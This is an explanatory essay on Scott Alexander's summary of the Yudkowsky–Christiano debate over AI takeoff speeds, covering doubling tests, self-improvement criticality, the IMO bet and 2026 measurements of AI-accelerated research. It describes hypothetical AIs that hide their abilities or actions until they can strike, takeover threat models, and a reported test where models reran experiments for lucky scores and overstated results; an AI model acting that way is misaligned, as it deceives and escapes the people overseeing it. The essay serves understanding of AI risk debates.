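# Scott Alexander's "Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds" as a distillation of a debate

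## The debate and the post that summarized it

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* is a long blog post that Scott Alexander (2022) published on his site, Astral Codex Ten, on 4 April 2022. It summarizes a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, about how suddenly AI will transform the world. The original debate is hard to follow because it is spread across more than a decade of essays, chat logs and comment threads. Alexander's summary can be read in one sitting, and AI Safety Fundamentals, a program of AI safety courses, includes it as a recorded reading.

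Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he helped start in 2000. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of the 2025 book he wrote with Nate Soares, gives the bluntest form of his position, which is that life on Earth ends if the major AI companies succeed in building what they are trying to build. Paul Christiano was one of OpenAI's top researchers in alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its builders intend. He later founded another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center.

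Alexander, a blogger, had watched Yudkowsky argue a version of the debate in 2008 as a blog reader, and he talked to Christiano before finishing the post. His own sympathies lie somewhere between the two. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* lists him among the bloggers who recommend Yudkowsky's 2025 book to general audiences but are much less certain of its main premise.

### What takeoff means and why its speed matters

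Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest effects on the world to transforming it. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect this transformation but disagree about what comes before it. Christiano expects a slow takeoff, in which AI's effects grow steeply but continuously and very large effects are visible before the most extreme ones. Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff, or "FOOM", in which AI jumps abruptly to overwhelming capability with little economic warning.

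The speed of takeoff affects what people who worry about AI should do now. In a slow takeoff, as Alexander describes it, everyone can see that something enormous is happening before it becomes deadly. Researchers can test how systems slightly below human ability respond, and governments have time to get involved. Nobody has to get every detail right in advance. But the process is messy, because many companies and states shape the outcome and none of them controls it alone.

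In a fast takeoff, transformative AI would arrive while most people still thought it was thirty years away. The theory of how to align it would already have to be complete, developed without trial and error. On the other hand, whoever built the first such system would have complete control over the process and, if wise enough, could do everything right without lobbying anybody. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff people expect, the less they should work on perfecting technical details ahead of time, and the more they should work on building the capacity to steer government and corporate policy.

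"Slow" is a misleading word for Christiano's view, because it suggests that the change is far off or will be leisurely. He expects AI to have a larger impact sooner, since weaker systems will already change a great deal before powerful ones exist. (Yudkowsky thinks this framing is unfair to his side, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the big impact later, counting from today.) *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* blames the label for a lot of wasted argument and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Alexander reached a similar view in a later Astral Codex Ten post, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. He compares gradual progress there to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is close in height to its neighbors but the slope is still too steep to ski safely. The post discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which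 AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years.

So a slow takeoff could give only a short warning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that produces a century of technological progress in a few years, with new weapons and hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in rapid succession. This could happen even if progress followed a smooth curve.

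### Christiano's test

Christiano proposed telling the two kinds of takeoff apart by whether world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He predicts that it will, and he also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

Doubling times are easier to picture as growth rates. If output doubles in $T$ years at a steady pace, its annual growth rate is $2^{1/T} - 1$.

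| Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years (roughly today's world) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

On Christiano's account, the world economy should grow by about 19% a year for four years, nearly seven times the present rate, before it grows by 100% in a single year. Suppose instead that growth ran at 3%, 3%, 10% and 40% in four successive years and then hit 100%. People would notice the speed-up in the 40% year, but output would have grown by only 63% over the four years before the explosive one, so the test would count this as a fast takeoff.

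AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) tested the four-to-one ratio that separates slow from fast takeoff against estimates of gross world product going back to prehistory. AI Impacts looked for periods in which output doubled in some number of years without having earlier doubled in four times as many, and found two. One lies between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, for which the records are sparse, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. By this measure the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff. A fast one would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years, though the oldest figures are too rough to rely on heavily.

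The same AI Impacts page gives an older scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A world that doubled its output in four years and soon afterwards in one would meet Christiano's definition of slow but could easily be moderate by Bostrom's. A reader who applies Bostrom's definition to Alexander's post will therefore think Christiano expects a much slower change than he does. Christiano is also less confident in his view than his role in the debate implies. He told Alexander that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

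Yudkowsky was willing to argue on these terms if an AI that consumes the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He was then happy to bet his case on there being no four-year doubling before it. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies. The test does distinguish the two men's predictions, but nobody would survive to see the result if Yudkowsky is right.

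### The source material

The argument began publicly in late 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. Hanson thought that AI would arrive as the Industrial Revolution did, through many inventions over decades. Yudkowsky thought that the decisive stretch could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which collects the posts, is about 730 pages long. It also includes a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011 and a summary by Kaj Sotala that predates Alexander's.

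In April 2013 MIRI released *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a 93-page technical report in which Yudkowsky tried to restate the question in economic terms. He asks about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from using its abilities to improve itself. He describes three possibilities, in which self-improvement fizzles out, gradually speeds up the whole economy, or feeds on itself and explodes. Yudkowsky presented the report as a compact successor to the 2008 debate, and in the later chats he kept citing it as an example of the level at which he wished people would argue.

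Christiano entered the debate with *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), an essay on his blog, dated 24 February 2018. It contains the doubling test, a short case for slow takeoff, and replies to a list of arguments for fast takeoff.

More than three years passed before Yudkowsky answered Christiano's essay at length. On 14 September 2021, in a chatroom where he had been talking with the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, he began to comment on it passage by passage. By the timestamps, he continued for over four hours before Christiano joined him for a live discussion. MIRI's index of the conversations lists two more between them, one on 20 and 21 September with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and one from 19 October to 27 November. The direct exchanges therefore continued, with breaks, for more than ten weeks. Alexander's post describes a protracted and indirect debate that ended in "a few hours"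 on the same chat channel, which roughly fits only the first night.

MIRI (2021) posted the first of these takeoff transcripts on its blog on 22 November 2021 and kept publishing the whole series of dialogues until February 2022. Bensinger edited and posted the series, the *2021 MIRI Conversations*, and kept the dialogues in chronological order. The index describes them as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The first takeoff page uses a color key to distinguish the two men's chat from other people's chat and from inline comments.

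That page alone, including the reader comments, runs to about 40,000 words, counting six characters to a word with spaces. Alexander's post is about 7,700 words, so it takes half an hour to read, compared with more than two and a half hours for the page. The 2013 report adds about 48,000 words. Together, those two sources are over eleven times as long as the post, even without the 2008 debate, the 2018 essay and both later chats. MIRI's index gives each conversation only a few lines, from which a reader learns what the sides believe but almost nothing about why.

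### Distillation

People in AI safety call the kind of work Alexander did here distillation, which means rewriting existing research or debate so that more people can understand it, without adding new results. The term owes much to Olah and Carter (2017), *Research Debt*, an essay in the machine-learning journal *Distill*. It argues that the less effort an author puts into explaining an idea, the more effort each reader needs to understand it, and that the author has to explain it only once while every reader has to repeat the work. Olah and Carter call this effort interpretive labor. When authors leave it undone, it accumulates as research debt, which they describe as the opposite of distillation.

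Their own example is a blog post with 100,000 readers, where saving each reader one second saves about thirty hours in total. Alexander's post can save much more time per reader. If a thousand people read it instead of the first transcript page, they save over two thousand hours in total. That saving is only real if they understand roughly what they would have understood from the original.

Olah and Carter insist that this is difficult because good explanation often transforms an idea and can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They conclude that a field can't hand the job to people who know the subject less well. In *Call For Distillers*, published the same week as Alexander's post, John Wentworth asked for more of this work in alignment research and named some of the skills it requires: finding the intuitive story behind an argument, inventing new examples,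 and explaining what the argument is for. He distinguished distillers who work directly with a researcher from independent ones who work from published material. Alexander belongs mostly to the second group, though he did talk with Christiano.

Both essays are about distilling research results, and a debate is harder to distill. An explainer can try different ways of presenting a theorem without changing the theorem itself. Yudkowsky and Christiano used different vocabularies and spent much of their debate working out what the other meant. Any clean statement of their disagreement is therefore partly the summarizer's own construction, and either of them might reject it.

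### Where the post stands and how it runs

The post is the third in a series. In the second, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried, Alexander said he had been trying "to review and summarize" Yudkowsky's recent dialogues on AI safety. The first, Alexander (2022), *Practically-a-book review*, was published on 18 January and covers Yudkowsky's dispute with Ngo over whether a capable AI can remain a mere tool. The second, Alexander (2022), *Biological anchors*, was published on 23 February and covers Cotra's method for estimating when human-level AI will arrive. The takeoff post was published on 4 April. A linkpost on the Effective Altruism Forum dates the takeoff post to March 2021, which can't be right because the chats it summarizes began that September.

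It has ten headings, some of them jokes.

| Heading | What the part does | Main material |
|---|---|---|
| Prelude: Yudkowsky Contra Hanson | Recalls the earlier debate and introduces Christiano | 2008 debate |
| Gradatim Ferociter | States Christiano's test and his reasons | 2018 essay |
| Why does this matter? | Sets out the stakes for safety work | Alexander's own exposition |
| Yudkowsky Contra Christiano | Gives Yudkowsky's objections | 2021 dialogues |
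| Fine, Let's Nitpick The Hell Out Of The Chimps Vs. Humans Example | Follows one analogy through several rounds | 2018 essay, 2021 dialogues |
| The Wimbledon Of Reference Class Tennis | Collects the rival historical comparisons | 2013 report, 2021 dialogues |
| Recursive Self-Improvement | Takes up AI that improves AI | 2013 report, 2018 essay, 2021 dialogues |
| The Actual Yudkowsky-Christiano Debate, Finally | Reports the live chat and the search for a bet, which ended in one about a mathematics contest | 2021 dialogues |
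| The Comments Section | Covers a dispute about trend lines | Reader comments, with replies from both men |
| And The Winner Is… | Gives a verdict, drawn from forecasts and a survey | Forecasting site, reader survey |

The live debate suggested by the title comes eighth in the post, after what Alexander calls preliminaries. He warns early on that he will tell the story "as if it all happened at once". In the part on recursive self-improvement, he presents eight years of writing as a short conversation, in which Yudkowsky poses a question from his 2013 report, Christiano "answers" with a passage from 2018, and Yudkowsky replies with a comment from September 2021.

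This makes the ideas easy to follow and is a large part of why the post is so much easier to read than its sources, but it distorts who was replying to whom. Christiano wrote his side of that exchange as a general answer to arguments for fast takeoff, three years before the retort that follows it in the post. The post mentions the years of the essay and the report elsewhere but doesn't date the quotations, so a reader who wants to know whether Christiano had a reply to Yudkowsky's 2021 criticism has to go back to the transcripts.

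## How the post restates each side

Yudkowsky's commentary on the 2018 essay follows the essay's headings through nine arguments for fast takeoff and repeatedly returns to chimpanzees. Alexander omits about half of the nine arguments and groups the material by subject, so readers can find what each man thinks about evolution, for example, in one place.

The drawback is that a reply can appear after a passage it did not answer. In the part of the post about chimpanzees, Alexander uses "He answers" to introduce two paragraphs from 2018 in which Christiano explains why evolution is a poor guide to AI, and "Eliezer answers" to introduce a long passage from 14 September 2021. In the transcript of Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that passage in response to Christiano's one-sentence summary of the point. He then quoted the second of the two paragraphs and gave it a separate,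 sharper reply, which Alexander leaves out. The post looks like a verbatim exchange here, but it includes Christiano's full argument and only the first of Yudkowsky's two replies.

Alexander also writes some of the arguments himself. After Yudkowsky's remarks on self-improvement, he asks "What would Paul respond here?" and supplies an answer, then two replies Yudkowsky might make, then his own objections to both replies. He labels these as guesses. But Christiano had addressed the same subject in the live chat, about an hour and a half after Yudkowsky's remarks, and described a much faster process than Alexander's guess does.

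### Christiano's case

Christiano's argument starts from the commonsense idea that whoever can build an impressive thing could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and that version would have mattered too. Alexander adds a graph of British output on which the Industrial Revolution disappears into a smooth exponential curve, and he says most individual technologies look similar. Noting that Christiano "doesn't give specifics", Alexander refers readers to collections of examples by the blogger Nintil and the researcher Katja Grace.

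Alexander's restatement of Christiano's argument adds examples of smooth progress that the original essay lacked, which is generous to Christiano. One of Yudkowsky's main complaints about the essay was that it treated smooth progress as the default without discussing particular cases that a critic could examine. Readers who first see the argument with the examples included will be puzzled when Alexander later quotes that complaint.

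The post is weaker than its source on competition, the other half of Christiano's case. Alexander says that AI companies will make any trivial change that improves their product tenfold. Christiano had a more specific argument about money, which the post omits along with Yudkowsky's reply. If somebody can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half as much for an AI that would merely transform it, because of the profits it would earn in the meantime. This explains why people would build and use the slightly worse version. Yudkowsky replied that the argument assumes alignment is easy, since nobody can profit from a powerful system that won't do as its owners intend. He said it also assumes that no threshold separates the half-price system from the full-price one.

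### Yudkowsky's four objections

Alexander sorts Yudkowsky's objections into two "contingent" disagreements and two "fundamental" ones.

The contingent arguments concern whether progress would show up in economic statistics. Governments can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology works, but an AI could destroy the world without government approval. A capable AI may also hide what it can do. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon, so its best plan is to act stupid for a year, during which growth looks disappointing, and then strike.

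Yudkowsky's fundamental objections are that the underlying progress isn't smooth. A country either has an atomic bomb or doesn't, and no slightly worse bomb comes first as a warning. Inventors also often succeed by finding a missing insight. The Wright brothers, for example, didn't succeed by quadrupling the wingspan of a failed airplane. On this view, the first transformative AI won't be a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with more parameters.

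Yudkowsky divides the ground differently in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He gives three reasons why an AI slightly worse than a world-changing one might not change the world:

- A system with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability.
- The environment has thresholds of its own.
- An AI can improve itself.

Both of Alexander's contingent objections concern the environment, but he turns these claims about what happens in the world into claims about misleading graphs. The first is that an AI has reason to wait while it can conceal only 95% of its actions and to strike once it can conceal all of them, so a small gain in ability completely changes its behavior. The second is that human operators may also hold back if showing off a system would attract unwelcome attention before it could do anything decisive.

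The difference matters because Yudkowsky's main prediction is ordinary growth followed by sudden death. In Alexander's first account of this prediction, regulation and deception hide a rise that is already under way. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth right up to the end even if nobody conceals anything, because he thinks world output returns to its trend after a disturbance, until an AI with advanced nanotechnology breaks the trend. Alexander also omits Christiano's answer on regulation, which was that today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, so AI in between should take an intermediate time. This didn't persuade Yudkowsky, who pointed out that open borders and more housing would already raise output enormously, yet governments forbid them.

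The post's treatment of the atomic bomb also needs correcting. Alexander writes that Yudkowsky expects AI progress to be discontinuous "even on the fundamental level". In the commentary, Yudkowsky guarantees that historians will be able to find precursors, whatever happens. An almost-critical nuclear pile existed in Chicago an hour before the critical one, and the Wright brothers built prototypes, though none that flew 80% slower. He grants that some step in the process is always continuous, but denies that nearly the same design must have nearly the same effect. Alexander says something close to this at the start of his account, where an AI's IQ triples every year and society transforms in the year it goes from 66 to 200, but he later departs from it.

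Yudkowsky is less categorical about the missing insight in the commentary than in the post. He says he can't rule out huge effects from a shallow system trained on massive data, and he warns readers not to treat any one of his scenarios as essential to his view. Scale also matters in his scenarios. In one, somebody assembles the pieces of general intelligence and then makes the resulting mind a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips.

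### Chimpanzees and humans

For hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced somewhat cleverer animals, and then one lineage went from living like chimpanzees to building spaceships. Alexander says the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase had dramatic results.

He then converts this into a timetable. Chimpanzees and humans are about 7 million years apart, which is 1.4% of the relevant history if that history began 500 million years ago. He counts AI research from 1955 (the Dartmouth workshop took place in 1956), which makes it 67 years old in 2022. 1.4% of that is about eleven months. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so a year between it and a human-level one would mean a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

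Alexander calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced". Its result depends on the choice of starting date. Starting from the origin of life, some 3.7 billion years ago, the same calculation gives less than seven weeks. Starting from the first primates, about 65 million years ago, it gives seven years, which would leave room for a four-year doubling.

Christiano replies that evolution steadily improves whatever it selects for, while other abilities can change abruptly as a side effect. Evolution was not selecting for technology or science, so chimpanzees may have been a few simple changes away from being far better at science, without any selection pressure to produce those changes. AI developers will select for usefulness directly, so usefulness should grow more evenly.

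Alexander explains this with an imaginary company that has never had a sales department. It designs brilliant products but sells almost none until the CEO hires salespeople, and then sales jump to millions overnight. The jump happens only because the CEO neglected something obvious for years, and AI companies won't be that careless.

The analogy conveys Christiano's point quickly but assumes what he has to prove. Everybody knows what a sales department is, but AI developers may badly want a system that generalizes as widely as a human does without knowing which change would produce one. Alexander also concludes that there "won't be any" such gaps, which is firmer than Christiano's own conclusion that smooth progress is much more likely.

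In the reply Alexander quotes, Yudkowsky says chimpanzees are useless because they lack generality. Human brains evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. He concedes that optimizing for generality should change the curve somewhat. He says the systems of 2021 already had an odd, shallow generality, but that this doesn't show that a system with a tenth of the impact must come before one with the full impact.

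Alexander leaves out a reply from Yudkowsky that is harder to answer. Yudkowsky calls Christiano's position an argument from ignorance, because it goes from "evolution was different" straight back to assuming that progress will be smooth. He argues that natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes. If humans gained so many abilities at once, then a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must be able to produce very wide generality. Whether such a design exists doesn't depend on what natural selection favored.

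Alexander says Christiano has convinced him not to put much weight on the example. He adds that someone who wants to avoid analogies shouldn't keep using this one. The complaint is only partly fair, since Yudkowsky uses humans as proof that a certain kind of design is possible, which is more than an analogy. But the proof gives no information about timing, which is what the two men disagree about. Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that AI would first become general while still weaker than a human, but he saw no reason why it should then stay weak for several years.

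### Reference class tennis

A reference class is a set of past cases used to predict a new one. In "reference class tennis", each side keeps proposing a class that supports its own prediction. Alexander illustrates the problem with an made-up exchange. One side argues that AI takeoff will be slow because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other argues that it will be fast because AI is an invention like the nuclear bomb. The exchange continues until the argument for slow takeoff is that a computer's metal case makes it like a turtle.

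Yudkowsky's preferred cases include Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, and two DeepMind systems: AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Christiano prefers the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess engines, ships, computers and world output. Alexander is fair to both lists, except that he says in passing that AlphaGo "really was" a discontinuous improvement. Christiano disputed nearly the same point in the live chat, saying that Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating the break in trend from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. He predicted that progress in Go would look unremarkable when plotted against research spending.

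The joke about turtles also obscures a difference between the lists. Christiano's cases are mostly totals over many inventions and firms, which tend to be smooth because individual jumps average out, while Yudkowsky's are mostly single inventions. Asking which kind a transformative AI would resemble is more useful than adding examples of either kind, which won't settle the question.

### Criticality

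Christiano thinks AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to nuclear physics. In a reactor, each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions, and the multiplication factor $k$ is the average number that each fission causes. A small increase in $k$, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows.

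Alexander says the metaphor confused him. He reasons that AI has no equivalent of neutron decay, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already critical. This overlooks the possibility that self-improvement slows down. If each improvement to an AI makes $k$ further improvements possible, the rate of improvement after $n$ rounds is $k^n$ times the starting rate, which shrinks when $k < 1$.

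| Rounds | $k = 0.999$ | $k = 1.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 148 |

When $k$ is below 1, the total number of improvements also can never exceed $1/(1-k)$ times the number in the first round, which is a thousand times for $k = 0.999$. The total can grow without limit if $k$ is above 1.

Diminishing returns can correspond to lost neutrons. If each discovery makes the next one harder to find by more than it helps the researcher, $k$ is below 1. In Alexander's own replacement for the metaphor, an immortal Elon Musk who can edit his brain takes a year to find a breakthrough worth one IQ point. The next might take longer, because the easy discoveries are gone, or less time, because Musk is now smarter. If every breakthrough takes 10% less time than the one before, an unlimited number of them fit into ten years, whereas if every one takes 10%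 longer, the tenth alone takes more than two years. These cases fall on either side of a critical point, which Christiano had also recognized. In the passage that Alexander quotes just before Yudkowsky's retort, Christiano describes AI systems that "fizzle out" after a few improvements and others that keep going.

But the metaphor doesn't establish that takeoff would be *sudden*. After a hundred rounds, the two columns in the table differ by only about a fifth. Five thousand rounds pass within minutes in a nuclear pile, but would take more than four hundred years at one round a month. The speed of an AI takeoff depends on how long each round lasts and how far $k$ rises above 1, and the comparison with a reactor provides neither number.

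### Mediocre self-improvement, then and now

Alexander guesses that Christiano would point to Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, as an AI that already contributes to AI research. Research would then mix human and AI labor, with the human share shrinking until a breakthrough needs only 0.001 hours of human work. Going from there to zero would make little difference. Yudkowsky might answer that no AI can do two thirds of the work without being able to do all of it, but Alexander objects that laboratory interns do this all the time. Or Yudkowsky might say that AI will pass through the intermediate levels in days. Alexander compares this to a traveler who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau and expects a huge cliff just out of sight. The cliff could be there, but believing in it takes more evidence than believing that the slope continues.

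The post's guess about Christiano's view is mostly right. In the live chat, Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, which would speed up coding a great deal before the end. He also expected that AI would at some point make humans and AI together twice as good at advancing AI. The next doubling might then take six months and the one after that three, and if the intervals kept halving, they would total only a year. A plateau with a constant slope therefore represents his view poorly and makes him sound calmer than he was.

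He also said his prediction would fail if human gatekeepers held things up so much that AI could never double the overall speed of research. And he thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research, and then one day started using it.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure such a doubling and asked what the graph's vertical axis would be. Five years later METR, an independent evaluator, attempted the measurement at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

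The axis was a company version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

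Tadepalli (2026) disputes the 80% in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, arguing that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling progress takes either about 3.5 times as much labor alone or twice as much of both inputs. Allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Alexander's production function omits computing power, so it can't represent this bottleneck.

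AI was also still poor at doing research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two leading models 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. A newer model that already knew the human method scored higher but still didn't match it.

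These results look a lot like Christiano's mediocre stage, in which AI speeds up research substantially but can't yet replace the researchers. They count against the idea that any AI able to do a large part of the work must be able to do all of it. The stage has also lasted a while. Yudkowsky had objected that "before" might mean five days rather than five years, but METR's assessment came more than five years after he and Christiano argued about whether Codex was useful.

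How much longer the stage will last depends on whether the gains outpace the growing difficulty of the work, which is the question of criticality. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that faster progress uses up easy discoveries faster, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. She estimates that this help now has to equal roughly a tenfold speed-up in researchers' labor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

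Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Christiano would then be right that mediocre self-improvement comes first, but he could still fail his own test, because the world economy would not have had time for a four-year doubling.

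## The bets each side would accept

Christiano's doubling test may give no answer until AI has already transformed the world, so he and Yudkowsky spent much of the autumn of 2021 looking unsuccessfully for something they could check sooner. Alexander explains that Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everyone suddenly dies, so the two views predict the same things for as long as anyone is alive to check.

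Yudkowsky said much the same in the comments under the first transcript. Christiano agreed that their near-term forecasts might coincide, but he thought they probably didn't. Alexander leaves out Christiano's objection that if the two views predict the same things until the end, Yudkowsky can't claim that events so far have proved him right. Yudkowsky had repeatedly said that AlphaGo and GPT-3 caught people who think like Christiano unprepared. Christiano had joined the discussion mainly to get predictions on the record, because each of them could look back at the same events and see evidence for his own side.

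### A world with trillions invested in AI

Yudkowsky and Christiano talked for two hours on the night of 14 September. Alexander correctly says they ended up discussing a world in which investors put hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars into AI. This was Christiano's picture of things getting crazy before the end. He put research spending at roughly $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for hardware, and he expected something more like trillions, largely in the hope of future profit. He said Google was already about 1% of the US economy, and that in this scenario it and its peers would be 10% to 20%.

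The sums matter because Christiano thinks a big laboratory can leap ahead where hardly anyone else is trying, as DeepMind did in Go with AlphaGo, but can't easily leap past an industry that has already invested trillions. Alexander conveys this clearly but is less accurate about Yudkowsky's reply. He calls Yudkowsky "mildly skeptical" that so much money would arrive, whereas Yudkowsky wrote that the scenario sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Yudkowsky thought regulators would stop AI from earning enough to attract the money, unless somebody got around them as Bitcoin had.

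Alexander is right that investment wasn't the crux (the point on which a change of mind would change the conclusion), but he doesn't say what was. Yudkowsky added that night that the trillions could arrive and still make no difference, because the system that ends the world might be a strange prototype outside the industry's mainstream, just as the Wright Flyer was a tiny part of what people were spending on traveling machines. In a November chat, he asked whether Christiano's view depended on transformative AI coming out of the heavily funded mainstream, and Christiano said that something like that was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". The post doesn't include this exchange, which is probably the closest they came to finding what they disagreed about.

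### The search for a prediction

Yudkowsky and Christiano considered several concrete questions on the first night. Christiano expected Codex to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double its income every year. Yudkowsky said he might bet on "literally anything else", since he wouldn't be surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Christiano wanted to bet only on jumps in value, because he was no more likely than Yudkowsky to be surprised by a product that earned nothing. Yudkowsky worried that competition could keep income low however useful the technology became.

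Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI, because he thought it was charging a tenfold markup that it couldn't sustain. He had made the same trade with his own money over the previous year and lost, since his other semiconductor shares rose 50% while Nvidia rose 70%. Nvidia has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Yudkowsky had no opposing forecast, so Christiano was disagreeing only with the market.

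The best candidate for a bet was whether world output would grow by 10% in any year before the world ended. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky said it was possible under his model, but he agreed that it would sound much more like Christiano's story coming true, as long as it wasn't a rebound from a pandemic. However, Yudkowsky couldn't win the bet until the world ended, because a year of 10% growth could still come at any time before then.

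Christiano eventually worked out why he and Yudkowsky were struggling to find a bet. Yudkowsky thinks a company could come out of nowhere with an AI that ends the world, but he doesn't expect one to come out of nowhere with a hugely profitable AI, because regulation and general sluggishness hold back profits. Money was their only general measure of whether an AI matters, so this ruled out most of the bets that are easy to state. Alexander's line about two worlds that look the same is a fair summary of the result, but he doesn't connect it to this reason.

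In November Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new system that had learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. He thought it might falsify Christiano's view outright. By one estimate, it needed about a quarter as much data as the system it built on. Christiano answered that a fourfold gain wasn't mind-blowing on a benchmark with few competitors, where he guessed the previous two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold. He said a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view.

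Christiano then answered each of Yudkowsky's questions about 2024 with a forecast. He guessed that machine translation would match a good bilingual speaker typing as fast as possible. He gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of achieving full self-driving and, if Tesla failed, gave its rival Waymo a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big US cities. Yudkowsky offered no competing numbers, and on translation he expected the same modest profits as Christiano. Even where they differed, Christiano expected Yudkowsky to lose only 10% to 20% on each question, so it would take many questions to show anything.

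### The mathematics bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high-school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Yudkowsky and Christiano discovered their disagreement about it in the comments under the first transcript. Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be surprised at all if an AI won gold in 2024, while Christiano put the chance at about 1%. Another commenter mentioned that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 8% for 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least double that, 16%, and that he would have to look into it before saying how much higher.

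Christiano looked through ten past contests to see what a very impressive theorem-proving program could manage. He found that four solved problems out of six are enough for gold more often than he had thought, and he raised his estimate. In February 2022 he set out the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*:

- An AI built before the contest wins gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%.
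- An AI built before the contest solves the hardest problem in one of those years. Christiano gave this 4% and Yudkowsky gave no figure. "Hardest" usually meant the sixth problem, with the third replacing it for certain combinations of subjects.

A silver or bronze medal would earn Yudkowsky nothing, and the only stake was credibility.

Alexander reports that Yudkowsky considers an AI win "before 2025" a little more likely than Christiano does. He gives no odds, so readers can't tell that "a little more likely" meant twice as likely. The date is a worse mistake, because it excludes the July 2025 contest, which decided the bet. The best AI result in 2024 was a silver medal, so anyone who relied on the post would have declared Christiano the winner.

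### What a win was worth

Christiano scored the forecasts by comparing the probabilities that the two men had given to whatever actually happened. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the winner's credit in bits, and one bit means that his forecast was twice as good. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \text{ bit},$$

and if none did, Christiano would get

$$\log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13 \text{ bits}.$$

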